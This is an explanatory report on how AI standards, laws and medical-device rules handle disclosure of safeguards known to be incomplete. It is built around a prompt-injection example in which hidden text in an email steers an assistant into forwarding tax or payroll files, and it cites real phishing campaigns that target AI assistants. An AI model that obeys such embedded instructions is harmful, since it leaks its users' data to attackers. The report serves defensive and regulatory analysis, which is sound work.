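# How AI safety standards should disclose mitigations known to be incomplete

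## Residual risk and two kinds of control

Developers of AI systems routinely release safeguards that they know will sometimes fail, and writers of safety standards must decide what developers should disclose about them. For example, a company might give its staff an AI assistant that reads and summarises incoming email and can send messages on a user's behalf. Occasionally, an outsider sends an email containing text meant for the assistant rather than the user, such as an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an unknown address. The developer has added a filter that screens emails for such text before the assistant reads them. The developer knew from testing that the filter stops most malicious emails but lets some through, and released the product anyway, which may have been a sensible decision.

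The case is only mildly hypothetical. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) uses nearly the same scenario, including the tax documents, to illustrate what could go wrong with an AI agent that works inside a web browser. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found real phishing emails carrying hidden instructions for AI assistants, though Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

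The filter is an incomplete mitigation, meaning a control that its developer knows will sometimes fail or will not cover every case. (Here, "control", "mitigation" and "safeguard" all mean any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe.) Telling customers that the filter is imperfect gives them little information, because every filter is imperfect. A more useful statement would include how often the filter fails, under what sort of attack, and what an attacker can do once an email gets through. The rest of this report is about how much of that information a standard should require, and who should see it.

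### Risk and what remains of it

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. An assistant with a one-in-a-hundred chance of leaking the payroll file therefore poses a much greater risk than one with the same chance of leaking the canteen menu.

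In the ISO/IEC guide, the probability of harm includes people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the event that can cause harm, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the email assistant, these are roughly how much outside mail it reads, how often a malicious email gets past the filter and steers it, and whether anyone notices in time to stop the message. The guide's definition of harm fits software less well. It covers injury to people's health and damage to property or the environment, and a leaked payroll file doesn't fit neatly into any of those. Here, harm also includes leaks and financial loss.

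Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied all the controls. ISO/IEC treat it as normal because every product has some. They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. They observe that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, so they advise drafters to avoid the word as a label where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". In their procedure, the designer identifies the likely users, the intended use, the foreseeable misuse and the hazards, then estimates the risk from each hazard and reduces it until it is tolerable, which need not mean zero. The email filter's misses are therefore not in themselves evidence of bad engineering, and if a standard treated every disclosure of residual risk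 as an admission of fault, developers would mostly learn not to disclose it.

A developer can give users two kinds of information about such a risk. Disclosure of residual risk describes what remains. For example, some malicious emails will get past the filter, and one that does could cause the assistant to forward anything in the mailbox. Information for safety explains what users should do or avoid to prevent the hazardous situation, such as not letting the assistant read strangers' mail while it has permission to send. OpenAI's post about its browser agent contains both. The admission that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" discloses residual risk, but without a number. The advice to limit the agent's access to logged-in accounts and to check its confirmation requests carefully is information for safety. A user could follow all of this advice without knowing how large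 the remaining risk is.

These statements pass along a chain, and ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, names each party in it. "Developers" create or adapt an AI model or system. "System Operators" deploy and maintain it in an organisation. The European Union's AI Act calls them deployers, the term used in the rest of this text. "End-users" are the employees and consumers who use the result. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as when a bank builds an assistant for its own staff, and ETSI notes that a deployer who changes a system may count as its provider under the AI Act. There are also people outside the chain, such as a client whose tax documents are in someone's inbox.

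The developer has tested the filter and has some idea how often it fails, but does not know what a given customer keeps in its mailboxes. The deployer knows that, and decides whether the assistant may write to outside addresses, but has not seen the tests. The employee who has to click "approve" on a draft may know neither the failure rate nor what the mailboxes contain. Very roughly, the developer has the evidence about probability and the deployer has the evidence about severity, so neither can estimate the risk alone. This seems to be the best basic reason for wanting disclosure.

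### Why the filter misses some emails

The malicious email contains a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or document that an AI system treats as an instruction although its user never gave it. The assistant runs on a large language model, which receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the emails as one stretch of text, then repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model therefore has no separate categories for data and instructions, only the next token. Developers can train a model to give priority to the user's instructions, or they can mark the email text as untrusted. Both measures help, but they add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

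Databases once had a problem that looks similar, and the fix for it worked. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Carelessly written programs used to insert whatever a visitor typed into a web form directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who typed SQL could get the database to run it. This attack is called SQL injection. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as values for the blanks. The database then treats that text only as data, whatever it contains. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

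A prompt has no equivalent of the blank, because nobody has found a place in it to put text that the model can process but is certain not to follow as an instruction. David C concludes that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was. Microsoft (2025) likewise describes detecting every injection with certainty as an open research problem. Filters have had time to improve since those two assessments, both from 2025, but in Mascellino's October 2026 report Barracuda was still advising that no single control would stop every variation. Engineers can, however, build a firm boundary outside the model, in ordinary code that determines what the assistant has access to and which actions it can take. This boundary limits what an attacker gains by fooling the model, though it does not make the model any harder to fool.

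### Making failures rarer and capping the damage

A rate-reducing control makes a failure rarer but leaves its possible severity unchanged. A bank card's PIN, for example, stops most thieves, but a thief who has watched the owner type it can take as much as the owner could. A bounding control caps the harm a failure can do, no matter how often failures occur. If a prepaid card holds £50, its owner can lose no more than £50, however careless they are.

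In the email assistant, the filter is the rate-reducing control. As a bounding control, the deployer could remove the assistant's ability to send anything to addresses outside the company. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 malicious emails arrive in a year and all of them would succeed without a filter. A filter that stops 98% reduces the successes fifty-fold, to 20, but any one of those could still make the assistant send the payroll file to a criminal. If the deployer instead blocks outside addresses and uses no filter, all 1,000 emails can steer the assistant, but none can make it send the payroll file out of the company. They can still make it send unwanted messages to staff.

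The 2% that got through in this example is an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a given test. Developers can report this figure for a filter more easily than any other, but it means little unless they also state how many attempts the test allowed and what kind of attacker it assumed. An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed than one who can send only a single email.

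Bounding controls are usually better for the harm they cap, but each cap applies only to a particular harm. Blocking outside addresses does not stop a summary from presenting a fraudulent invoice as urgent, and in the campaign Barracuda described, the hidden text was meant to make the assistant present the phishing email as trustworthy to its human reader. A developer who calls a system "bounded" without naming the harm has therefore disclosed very little. Caps can also remove useful functions. An assistant that cannot write to outside addresses cannot answer customers, which may be why the company bought it. Microsoft concedes a similar trade-off even for a milder restriction in Outlook, where the assistant can draft an email but the user has to approve the text and send it. It is not obvious whether this approval is a cap or another imperfect filter, since the user may be in a hurry when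 clicking "send".

"Rate-reducing" and "bounding" are this report's own terms and probably don't appear in standards. The more common terms in the sources are reducing the likelihood or impact of an attack, which David C uses, and probabilistic and deterministic measures. The likelihood-and-impact wording is close in meaning, but an "impact" measure may reduce the damage without setting a firm limit on it.

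The vendors' distinction between probabilistic and deterministic defences needs more caution. Microsoft calls a defence probabilistic if it lowers the chance of an attack but may not prevent or detect every instance, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will not succeed. It applies both terms to preventing an injection, detecting it, and preventing its impact. Most probabilistic defences are rate-reducing and many deterministic ones are bounding, but a list of forbidden phrases is an exception. A rule that blocks any email containing a listed phrase is deterministic, since it blocks that phrase every time. Yet an attacker can reword the email, and David C warns against relying on such lists because the possible rewordings are endless. The list therefore makes successful attacks somewhat rarer without being bounding. If a standard asked developers only for an inventory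 of their deterministic controls, the inventory would include both the phrase list and the block on outside addresses, and a deployer could easily take them to be equivalent.

### Standards, laws and company frameworks

Three sorts of document could oblige a developer to say any of this, and they bind in different ways. The European Union (2024) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application, and with which compliance is not compulsory. The ETSI standard is full of sentences about what developers "shall" do, but they amount to conditions for claiming to follow it. A developer who makes no such claim breaks no law merely by ignoring them. (A customer can still write the standard into a contract, and a legislature can write it into a statute.)

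A law binds everyone within its scope. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) summarizes California's SB 53 as requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which risks it tests for, which safeguards it applies and when it will release a model. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and describe most risk management of this kind as voluntary. Under the state laws, however, a company can now have a legal duty to publish a framework whose contents it largely chooses. Moses objects that the disclosures are mostly the developers' own work, and that no rule in California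 sets a substantive safety level a model must meet before release. A standard could at least specify the form of disclosure, so that two developers reporting on two filters would have to give the same kinds of information.

There are four main views on how to disclose incomplete mitigations. Medical device and machinery rules require manufacturers to reduce the risk first and then tell users what remains. Functional safety engineers, who design automatic protection such as emergency shutdown systems, state a failure rate and the conditions under which it holds. Security agencies, including the NCSC, emphasise controls that limit damage, and a strict version of their view would give developers credit only for those controls. AI developers tend to favour layering many imperfect safeguards and reporting how well they perform. The choice between these views depends largely on four questions: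 whether anyone can reliably distinguish controls that make failures less frequent from controls that limit the damage, and measure both; whether disclosure raises or lowers the developer's liability; whether auditors can check a developer's disclosures without the published version helping attackers; and whether deployers act on what developers tell them.

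## What AI standards, laws and company frameworks already require

Several standards, laws and company frameworks already call for the developer of the email filter to disclose what the filter misses. Most are voluntary, not yet in force, or apply only to dangers much larger than a leaked payroll file. Some call for disclosure to the deployer, some to end-users, and some only to a regulator. Very few distinguish controls that make failures rarer from controls that cap the damage.

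### Telling deployers about threats that have no fix

ETSI's December 2025 standard comes closest to dealing with incomplete mitigations directly. Under Provision 5.1.3-2, developers "shall" tell deployers about AI security threats "that cannot be resolved by Developers", so that deployers can work out how someone might attack their own systems. Deployers "shall" then inform end-users. These are requirements, at least for an organisation that claims to follow the standard. The message "should" include detailed descriptions of the risks, their potential impacts and recommended actions, but in ETSI's vocabulary "should" marks only a recommendation.

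A developer could therefore comply by including one sentence warning that the assistant may be vulnerable to prompt injection. The deployer would learn that the weakness exists, but not how often the filter misses an attack or what an attacker can do when it does.

It is also unclear when a threat counts as one that developers cannot resolve. The developer of a filter that stops 98% of malicious emails might argue that this resolves the threat well enough, so there is nothing to communicate. Examples in ETSI's companion guide, from May 2025, suggest that the developer should still tell deployers about the remaining risk. In one, the developer of an app that summarises documents tells deployers that it may be vulnerable to prompt injection, so that they can add measures such as checks on PDF files. In another, deployers of a fraud-detection model learn that they should monitor its inputs because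 of the "residual" risk of attacks that evade the model. That example makes little sense unless the provision covers threats that the developer has partly dealt with. This seems the better reading, but a developer can conform to the standard without following the guide.

In provision 5.1.3-4, ETSI acknowledges in general terms that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite controls. It does not say higher than what, but presumably means ordinary software. The statement accompanies a recommendation that developers and deployers keep monitoring their systems, but it creates no duty to tell anyone about the remaining risk.

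Other duties in the standard vary in force. Developers "should" share their test findings with deployers and "should" cover guardrails, limitations and potential failure modes in their documentation. Deployers "shall" give end-users guidance that highlights limitations and potential failure modes, and an outside developer "shall" give deployers the information they need to help users. The company must therefore tell employees that the assistant can fail, but the developer is not required to give the company's security team the test results that show how often. This seems backwards, because the security team is the one that could change the assistant's permissions.

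ETSI requires something close to a bounding control, though it does not ask developers to sort their controls into kinds. Developers and deployers "shall" give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of those permissions. The guide suggests listing every integration and its permissions, then asking a security specialist what harm they could cause. For the email assistant, the answer would supply much of the missing information about severity. But no provision specifically requires anyone to pass the list on, and the rule does not limit the harm when the product needs the dangerous permission.

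In the United States, the nearest equivalent is in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Under its item MANAGE 1.4, an organisation documents the negative residual risks to "downstream acquirers" and end-users, but it could do so without showing them the document. NIST also defines these residual risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which doesn't clearly cover incomplete mitigations. The filter does mitigate the risk, so a careless reader could leave the 2% it misses out of the sum. ISO/IEC avoids that problem by defining residual risk as whatever remains after the controls.

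### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main provisions on residual risk apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk, such as AI for recruitment or safety components in certain regulated products. An assistant that ranks job applicants from their emailed CVs probably falls in that class, while one that summarises office email probably does not. ETSI's guide similarly rates prompt injection as a high risk in its example of a recruitment app and a low risk in its example of an app that summarises internal documents.

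These provisions do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because of delays in preparing standards. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore buy a recruitment assistant in mid-2027 and use it for years without receiving any of the information described below.

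The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires the provider (roughly, the developer) to manage risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment. It must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, apply mitigation and control measures where appropriate to the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and sometimes training. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. For example, a provider could set a maximum share of injected CVs that may change the ranking. It could then disclose that number, though Article 9 does not itself require it to.

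Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate, whether by design or by supplying technical information. It covers prompt injection because, although nobody can eliminate that risk, providers can mitigate it with a filter or with advice to restrict permissions. The article excludes risks that nobody can reasonably reduce, which is odd for disclosure because deployers would presumably want to hear about those risks most.

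In the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions for use must tell deployers the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested the system against and that they can expect. The instructions must also state any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that level, and circumstances of use or foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For the recruitment assistant, this should include how well it resisted injected text in CVs and what could make it do worse, which is considerably more than ETSI's firm minimum.

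The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires the instructions to declare accuracy metrics but has no matching rule for a cybersecurity metric. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant aspects of performance. Until there is an agreed measure of cybersecurity, one provider might report an attack success rate against a persistent attacker, while another might report that its cybersecurity is "high". An accuracy figure can't replace such a measure because, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, a model can behave as expected on ordinary test data and still change its output when the input contains a perturbation.

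Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack. The list does not name prompt injection, but one of its categories, inputs designed to make a model err, describes it fairly well. The requirement covers both stopping attacks and dealing with their consequences, but a provider does not have to explain which of its measures does which, or whether any of them puts a firm limit on the harm.

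CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard intended to support the Act, has separate clauses on a hierarchy of risk control and on evaluating residual risk. It would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but let them choose the acceptable level. VDE, a German engineering association, describes the hierarchy as inherently safe design, then protective measures, then user information and training. According to VDE, the provider communicates accepted residual risks in the instructions for use, and may not market the system if the overall residual risk is unacceptable.

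VDE holds that Article 9 itself sets no order of priority, which is debatable because the article reserves mitigation measures for risks that design cannot eliminate. The hierarchy does not separate the two kinds of control, since the email filter and a block on outside addresses could both count as protective measures. The hierarchy comes from product safety, where ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses a similar one. The draft has been out for comment since May 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

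EU lawmakers have openly accepted incomplete mitigations in one narrow area. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited providers from marketing systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate non-consensual intimate images, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards are in place. Under a recital in the Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A control that only reduces the rate can therefore be enough, even for a serious harm. However, the recital gives no figure for "sufficiently" and does not require providers to publish the rate they achieved.

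### Duties on the developers of the underlying models

The company that sells the email assistant may have bought access to the model from another company, in which case it also depends on disclosure. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well. But "limitations" is broad, and a provider could mention that its model is susceptible to prompt injection without saying how often attacks succeed.

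Developers of the most capable models have further duties concerning systemic risks, meaning risks with large-scale effects across the EU. They can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the underlying duties either way. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, which explains why the remaining systemic risk is acceptable and describes the safety mitigations and their limitations. This is perhaps the clearest requirement to describe a safeguard's weaknesses among the instruments covered here. However, signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where assessing or mitigating systemic risk requires it.

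The code instead divides mitigations into safety mitigations, which affect what the model does or who can use it, and security mitigations, which protect it from theft and tampering. Filtering a model's outputs and restricting access to it are both safety mitigations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write safety frameworks that describe how they assess catastrophic risks, apply mitigations and review whether those mitigations are adequate. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and they normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state agency. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to separate rate-reducing controls from bounding controls or to publish a failure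 rate for either.

Their scope is a larger obstacle for the email example. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model. The theft of a payroll file falls far below that threshold. Company frameworks have a similar focus. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A deployer could therefore read every published framework without learning how often its assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email.

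### Selling a product with a known weakness

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products, might appear to forbid some incomplete mitigations altogether. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operational conditions. Developers of email assistants know about prompt injection, and attackers already attempt it. Read literally, the rule could keep any assistant that reads outside email off the EU market.

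That is probably too strict. The requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, and the Act's general aim is appropriate, not perfect, security. A manufacturer could argue that its assessment justifies selling an assistant with a good filter and some remaining risk.

The manufacturer could also argue that a "vulnerability" is a specific flaw, such as one form of hidden text that gets past the filter, and not the general tendency of language models to follow instructions in what they read. It would then fix each flaw it knew about before release. This is workable, but it gives companies a reason to test their filters less, because they would have to fix only the flaws they knew about.

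A more useful reading would depend on whether an attacker can use the weakness effectively. If the assistant cannot write to outside addresses, the weakness is arguably no longer exploitable for stealing the payroll file. With only the 98% filter, an attacker who sends 50 emails can expect about one to get through, if each has the same chance. But an attacker also has some chance of guessing a password, and nobody concludes that passwords are unlawful. A filter must also be good enough at some failure rate, and the Act does not specify that rate.

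The Act goes further than most of the other instruments in recognising different kinds of control. It requires manufacturers to limit the ways into a product and, separately, to reduce the impact of an incident. But reducing an impact does not necessarily cap it, and manufacturers do not have to tell users which of these each control does.

The Act's disclosure duties are less suited to a permanent weakness. Manufacturers must publish information about a vulnerability once they have released an update that fixes it. No such update is in prospect for prompt injection as a whole, so this duty may never apply to it, even if manufacturers publish details of individual flaws they have fixed. Manufacturers must also tell users, in the product's instructions, about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to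 notify the authorities and inform affected users when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability. This notice could be valuable, but it comes after the attacks have started.

### What companies report voluntarily

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, has a voluntary reporting framework run by the OECD. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's reports as self-attested and unverified. Twenty-four organisations took part in the first round, and reviewers found their answers high-level and hard to compare. Version 2.0, released in May 2026, replaces open-ended questions with structured ones and has separate questions for model developers, application providers and deployers. It also explicitly covers AI agents. But it has no questions about which risks organisations face or which mitigation addresses which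 risk. The email assistant's developer could therefore describe an impressive risk management process without mentioning prompt injection.

Saeri and colleagues also looked at what big companies publish voluntarily. They compared 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including all of the top 100, with a list of 24 AI risks. Of the top 100, 71 reported at least one mitigation. The researchers had planned to match each mitigation to the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail, so the study's only reported result on mitigations is the count of 71.

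Only 68 of the same 100 companies acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three companies must have reported a mitigation without acknowledging any of those risks. Only 15 acknowledged security vulnerabilities in AI systems, the category that would most naturally include prompt injection. The researchers put that share at about 2% for the largest 1,000 companies.

These figures are limited evidence about developers, because nearly all of the top 100 are deployers and only 13 develop general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic are absent because the sample includes only publicly listed companies. A supplier might also send a bank detailed test results under a confidentiality agreement, which a search of public documents would not find. The study does show that the public record is of little use for judging a particular safeguard.

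Saeri and colleagues recommend that reporting frameworks require companies to link each mitigation to a risk. They note that ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI within an organisation, provides a basis for this because it requires a statement listing every control and justifying its inclusion or exclusion. They also draw a parallel with climate reporting: after the United Kingdom made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. The parallel is encouraging but imperfect, because safeguards lack a common unit like the one used for emissions. A deployer could use the link to see what the email filter is for, but not how well it works.

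The table compares the duties on the points that matter most for an incomplete mitigation.

| Instrument | Who tells whom | Does it bind? | Does it separate kinds of control? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI standard | Developer tells deployer, who tells end-users | Voluntary | No, though it requires minimal permissions | Impacts and test findings are only recommended content |
| NIST framework, MANAGE 1.4 | Organisation documents the risk | Voluntary | No | No duty to pass the document on |
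| AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 15 | Provider tells deployer | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk systems | No | No set metric for cybersecurity |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model provider tells companies building on the model | Yes, since August 2025 | No | "Limitations" need not include failure rates |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Model developer tells the AI Office | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | No, it separates safety from security | Deployers see a summary at most |
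| SB 53 | Developer tells the public, and reports incidents to the state | Yes, since January 2026 | No | Covers only catastrophic risks |
| RAISE Act | Developer tells the public, and reports incidents to the state | Yes, from January 2027 | No | Similar focus on extreme harms |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer tells users and authorities | Yes, partly since September 2026 and fully from December 2027 | Partly, through a separate duty to reduce impact | Publication of a vulnerability waits for a fix |
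| Hiroshima framework 2.0 | Organisation tells the public | Voluntary | No | No link between mitigation and risk |

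## Medical device and machinery rules on telling users what remains

The hierarchy in the draft European AI standard, from safe design down to user information, comes from makers of medical devices and machinery, who have sold products with imperfect safeguards for decades. Some risk usually remains after every step. If that risk is acceptable, the manufacturer may sell the product but must tell users about the risk. Johner Institute's *Risk mitigation through information*, a guide for device manufacturers, compares this disclosure to the list of side effects in a medicine's package insert, which few patients take as an admission that the medicine is badly made.

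### Design first, instructions last

ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) sets out this procedure in detail. It applies to software and hardware, and to risks from poor data security as well as from electricity or moving parts. It also treats data as property that a device can damage, so a lost or corrupted file fits its definition of harm better than the one in ISO/IEC's general guide.

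Under clause 7.1, a manufacturer facing an unacceptable risk "shall" use one or more of three options, in this order of priority:

1. inherently safe design and manufacture
2. protective measures in the device itself or in the manufacturing process
3. information for safety and, where appropriate, training for users.

Annex A.2.7.1 justifies the order by how reliably each option keeps working. A safe design is part of the device, so it is likely to remain effective. Even a well-designed guard can fail, or someone can bypass it, and users may not follow the instructions. This is hard to disagree with, although ISO attributes it to experience and gives no figures.

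An inherently safe design for the email assistant might let it summarise mail but not send it. The filter and the block on outside addresses would be protective measures. Advice to switch off sending before the assistant reads strangers' mail would be information for safety. A developer following ISO 14971 could not go straight to the advice if one of the other options was practicable.

However, the developer also defines the product's intended use. If that use includes answering customers, an assistant that cannot send mail is no longer a safer design of the same product, so the developer can start from the second option. ISO 14971 partly deals with this. It suggests but does not require that manufacturers consider changing the intended use if they have tried everything else and a risk remains unacceptable.

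As in the draft AI standard, the order of controls in ISO 14971 does not depend on whether a control is rate-reducing or bounding, although a note to clause 7.1 recognises that a control can reduce the severity of a harm, its probability, or both. For example, an insulin pump's reservoir may hold less than a dangerous dose, which caps the harm from an overdose. Its casing may keep out static electricity, which only makes certain faults rarer. ISO 14971 ranks these two controls equally because both are design measures.

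### Checking that each control works

Clause 7.2 requires the manufacturer to verify first that each control is in the finished product, and then that it is effective. For a drug injector, a test of dose accuracy can serve as the second check. Annex A.2.7.2 extends the effectiveness check to information for safety, and suggests usability tests to find out whether an instruction works. In principle, therefore, a warning must be shown to work, just as an alarm must.

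The manufacturer must also look for new risks that the controls create. An email filter, for example, might withhold a genuine and urgent message from a hospital.

Applied to the email assistant, the effectiveness check would produce much of the information a deployer needs, including the share of malicious emails the filter missed. But the manufacturer keeps the result in its risk management file, a set of internal records that auditors inspect. Clause 7.2 does not require the manufacturer to give the result to customers.

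The risk of prompt injection is also hard to measure, a problem that ISO 14971 acknowledges. Good quantitative data are often scarce, particularly for new devices and security risks, and there is no consensus on how to calculate the probability of a systematic fault (one built into the design rather than caused by wear). The standard therefore allows qualitative estimates. If the manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, it must list the possible consequences and use them to decide what to control. In functional safety standards, by contrast, a numerical failure rate is central.

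For such cases, Annex A.2.7.2 advises concentrating on verifying that the controls work. The email assistant's developer can't know how many criminals will write to a particular customer, but it can test the filter against a specified set of attacks. It can also list what the assistant can do after a successful attack. That would be an honest disclosure even without an overall probability.

### Judging the remainder and disclosing it

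After applying the controls, the manufacturer compares the residual risk with criteria it set in advance. ISO 14971 requires objective criteria but does not specify an acceptable level of risk, because it covers many kinds of devices and laws and values differ between countries. If a risk does not meet the criteria and further control is not practicable, the manufacturer may gather evidence that the benefits of the intended use outweigh the risk, which can allow even a high-risk device to reach the market.

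That last step would not transfer easily to office software. ISO 14971 defines benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, patient management or public health, and rules out weighing residual risks against economic or business advantages. An email assistant mainly saves time, which is largely an economic advantage for the company that deploys it. An AI standard that used this procedure would have to specify which benefits count, and who must receive them, before a developer could use them to justify a leak.

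Clause 8 then covers the risk of the device as a whole. A device can pass the test for each hazard and still carry too much risk overall, especially if it is complex. If the manufacturer judges the overall residual risk acceptable, it "shall" inform users of "significant" residual risks and include the necessary information in the accompanying documentation. According to annex A.2.8, this is meant to let users make informed decisions about using the device.

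This duty is firmer than ETSI's because it applies whether or not the developer could have resolved the threat. But the email filter's developer could still argue that the 2% the filter misses is not "significant", a word the standard does not define.

Annex A.2.8 weakens the duty further by leaving the manufacturer to decide "what and how much information" to provide. ISO's only stated defence is that many countries take a similar approach. A better defence is that the same clause covers tongue depressors and heart pumps, and a mandatory list of every remaining risk would be long, repetitive and probably unread. But the manufacturer still decides which risks are acceptable, which of those are significant, and how much to reveal about them. Two companies with identical filters could both comply even if one gave a miss rate in its manual and the other warned only that "no security measure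 is perfect".

Checking compliance with clause 8 involves inspecting both the risk management file and the documentation that users receive, so an auditor who found the 2% in the file but not in the manual would have some basis for objecting. But the auditor would be questioning the manufacturer's judgement, with no fixed minimum to cite.

Disclosures can also go out of date, particularly when attackers adapt. Clause 10 requires manufacturers to keep collecting information after sale and to review whether the residual risk is still acceptable. If the risk is no longer acceptable, they "should" consider whether devices already on the market need action. Manufacturers have no explicit duty to send existing users a revised figure when a risk grows but stays acceptable.

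### An insulin pump, from static shock to manual

An example in the standard's annex C shows how a hazard can lead to harm. The hazard is that an infusion pump may fail to deliver insulin. In the foreseeable sequence of events, a patient carrying a static charge touches the pump, and the discharge disables the pump and its alarms. The hazardous situation is that a patient with high blood glucose is receiving no insulin and no warning. The possible harms are minor organ damage and decreased consciousness.

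The example in ISO 14971 ends there, so the controls and figures that follow are invented. Under the standard, a manufacturer may calculate the probability of harm by multiplying the chance that the hazardous situation occurs (P1) by the chance that it then leads to harm (P2). Suppose that, without controls, a silent stoppage happens once in 1,000 years of use and one stoppage in ten harms the patient. Harm is then expected once in 10,000 years of use.

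The manufacturer first redesigns the casing so that static discharges stop the pump a tenth as often. It then adds a second alarm on a separate circuit. This alarm sounds in nine out of ten of the remaining stoppages, and patients who hear it act in time. Silent stoppages now happen once in 100,000 years of use, and harm once in a million years.

The manual can reduce the rate further by including information for safety, such as "Check your blood glucose every four hours, even if no alarm has sounded." If tests show that enough patients follow this instruction to halve the chance that a silent stoppage causes harm, the rate falls to once in two million years.

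Another sentence might read: "In rare cases, static electricity can stop the pump without setting off an alarm, which may cause drowsiness or organ damage." This discloses residual risk. It helps a patient and doctor choose between this pump and another treatment, but it does not make a stoppage rarer or less harmful for someone who uses the pump, so the rate stays at one in two million. All of these controls reduce the rate without changing the severity, but someone reading the manual would not learn this unless the manufacturer chose to explain it.

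### The 2012 dispute over credit for warnings

European regulators once appeared to hold that the manufacturer should record the pump's risk as one in a million, no matter how well the instruction to check blood glucose worked. The dispute began with *Essential Requirements*, the first annex of the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices. The annex also set out three steps, but the last was to inform users of residual risks "due to any shortcomings of the protection measures adopted". That step did not mention instructions. Section 13.1 covered those, requiring each device to carry the information needed to use it safely and properly.

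ISO 14971 was a harmonised standard under this directive, so a manufacturer that followed it could claim a presumption of conformity with the parts of the law the standard covered. In November 2010 the European Commission formally objected to the use of several harmonised standards, including ISO 14971. This led to a new European edition, whose British version is BSI's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2012). The requirements stayed the same, but revised annexes, including Annex ZA, listed seven "content deviations" where the standard departed, or seemed to depart, from EU law.

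Most of the seven points in Annex ZA concerned how much discretion manufacturers had. For example, the annex required them to reduce every risk as far as possible, including negligible ones, without regard to economic considerations. The seventh point noted that the standard counted information for safety as a control, while the directive referred to informing users about residual risks. The annex concluded from this that the information does not reduce the risk any further, and that manufacturers "shall not attribute any additional risk reduction to the information given to the users".

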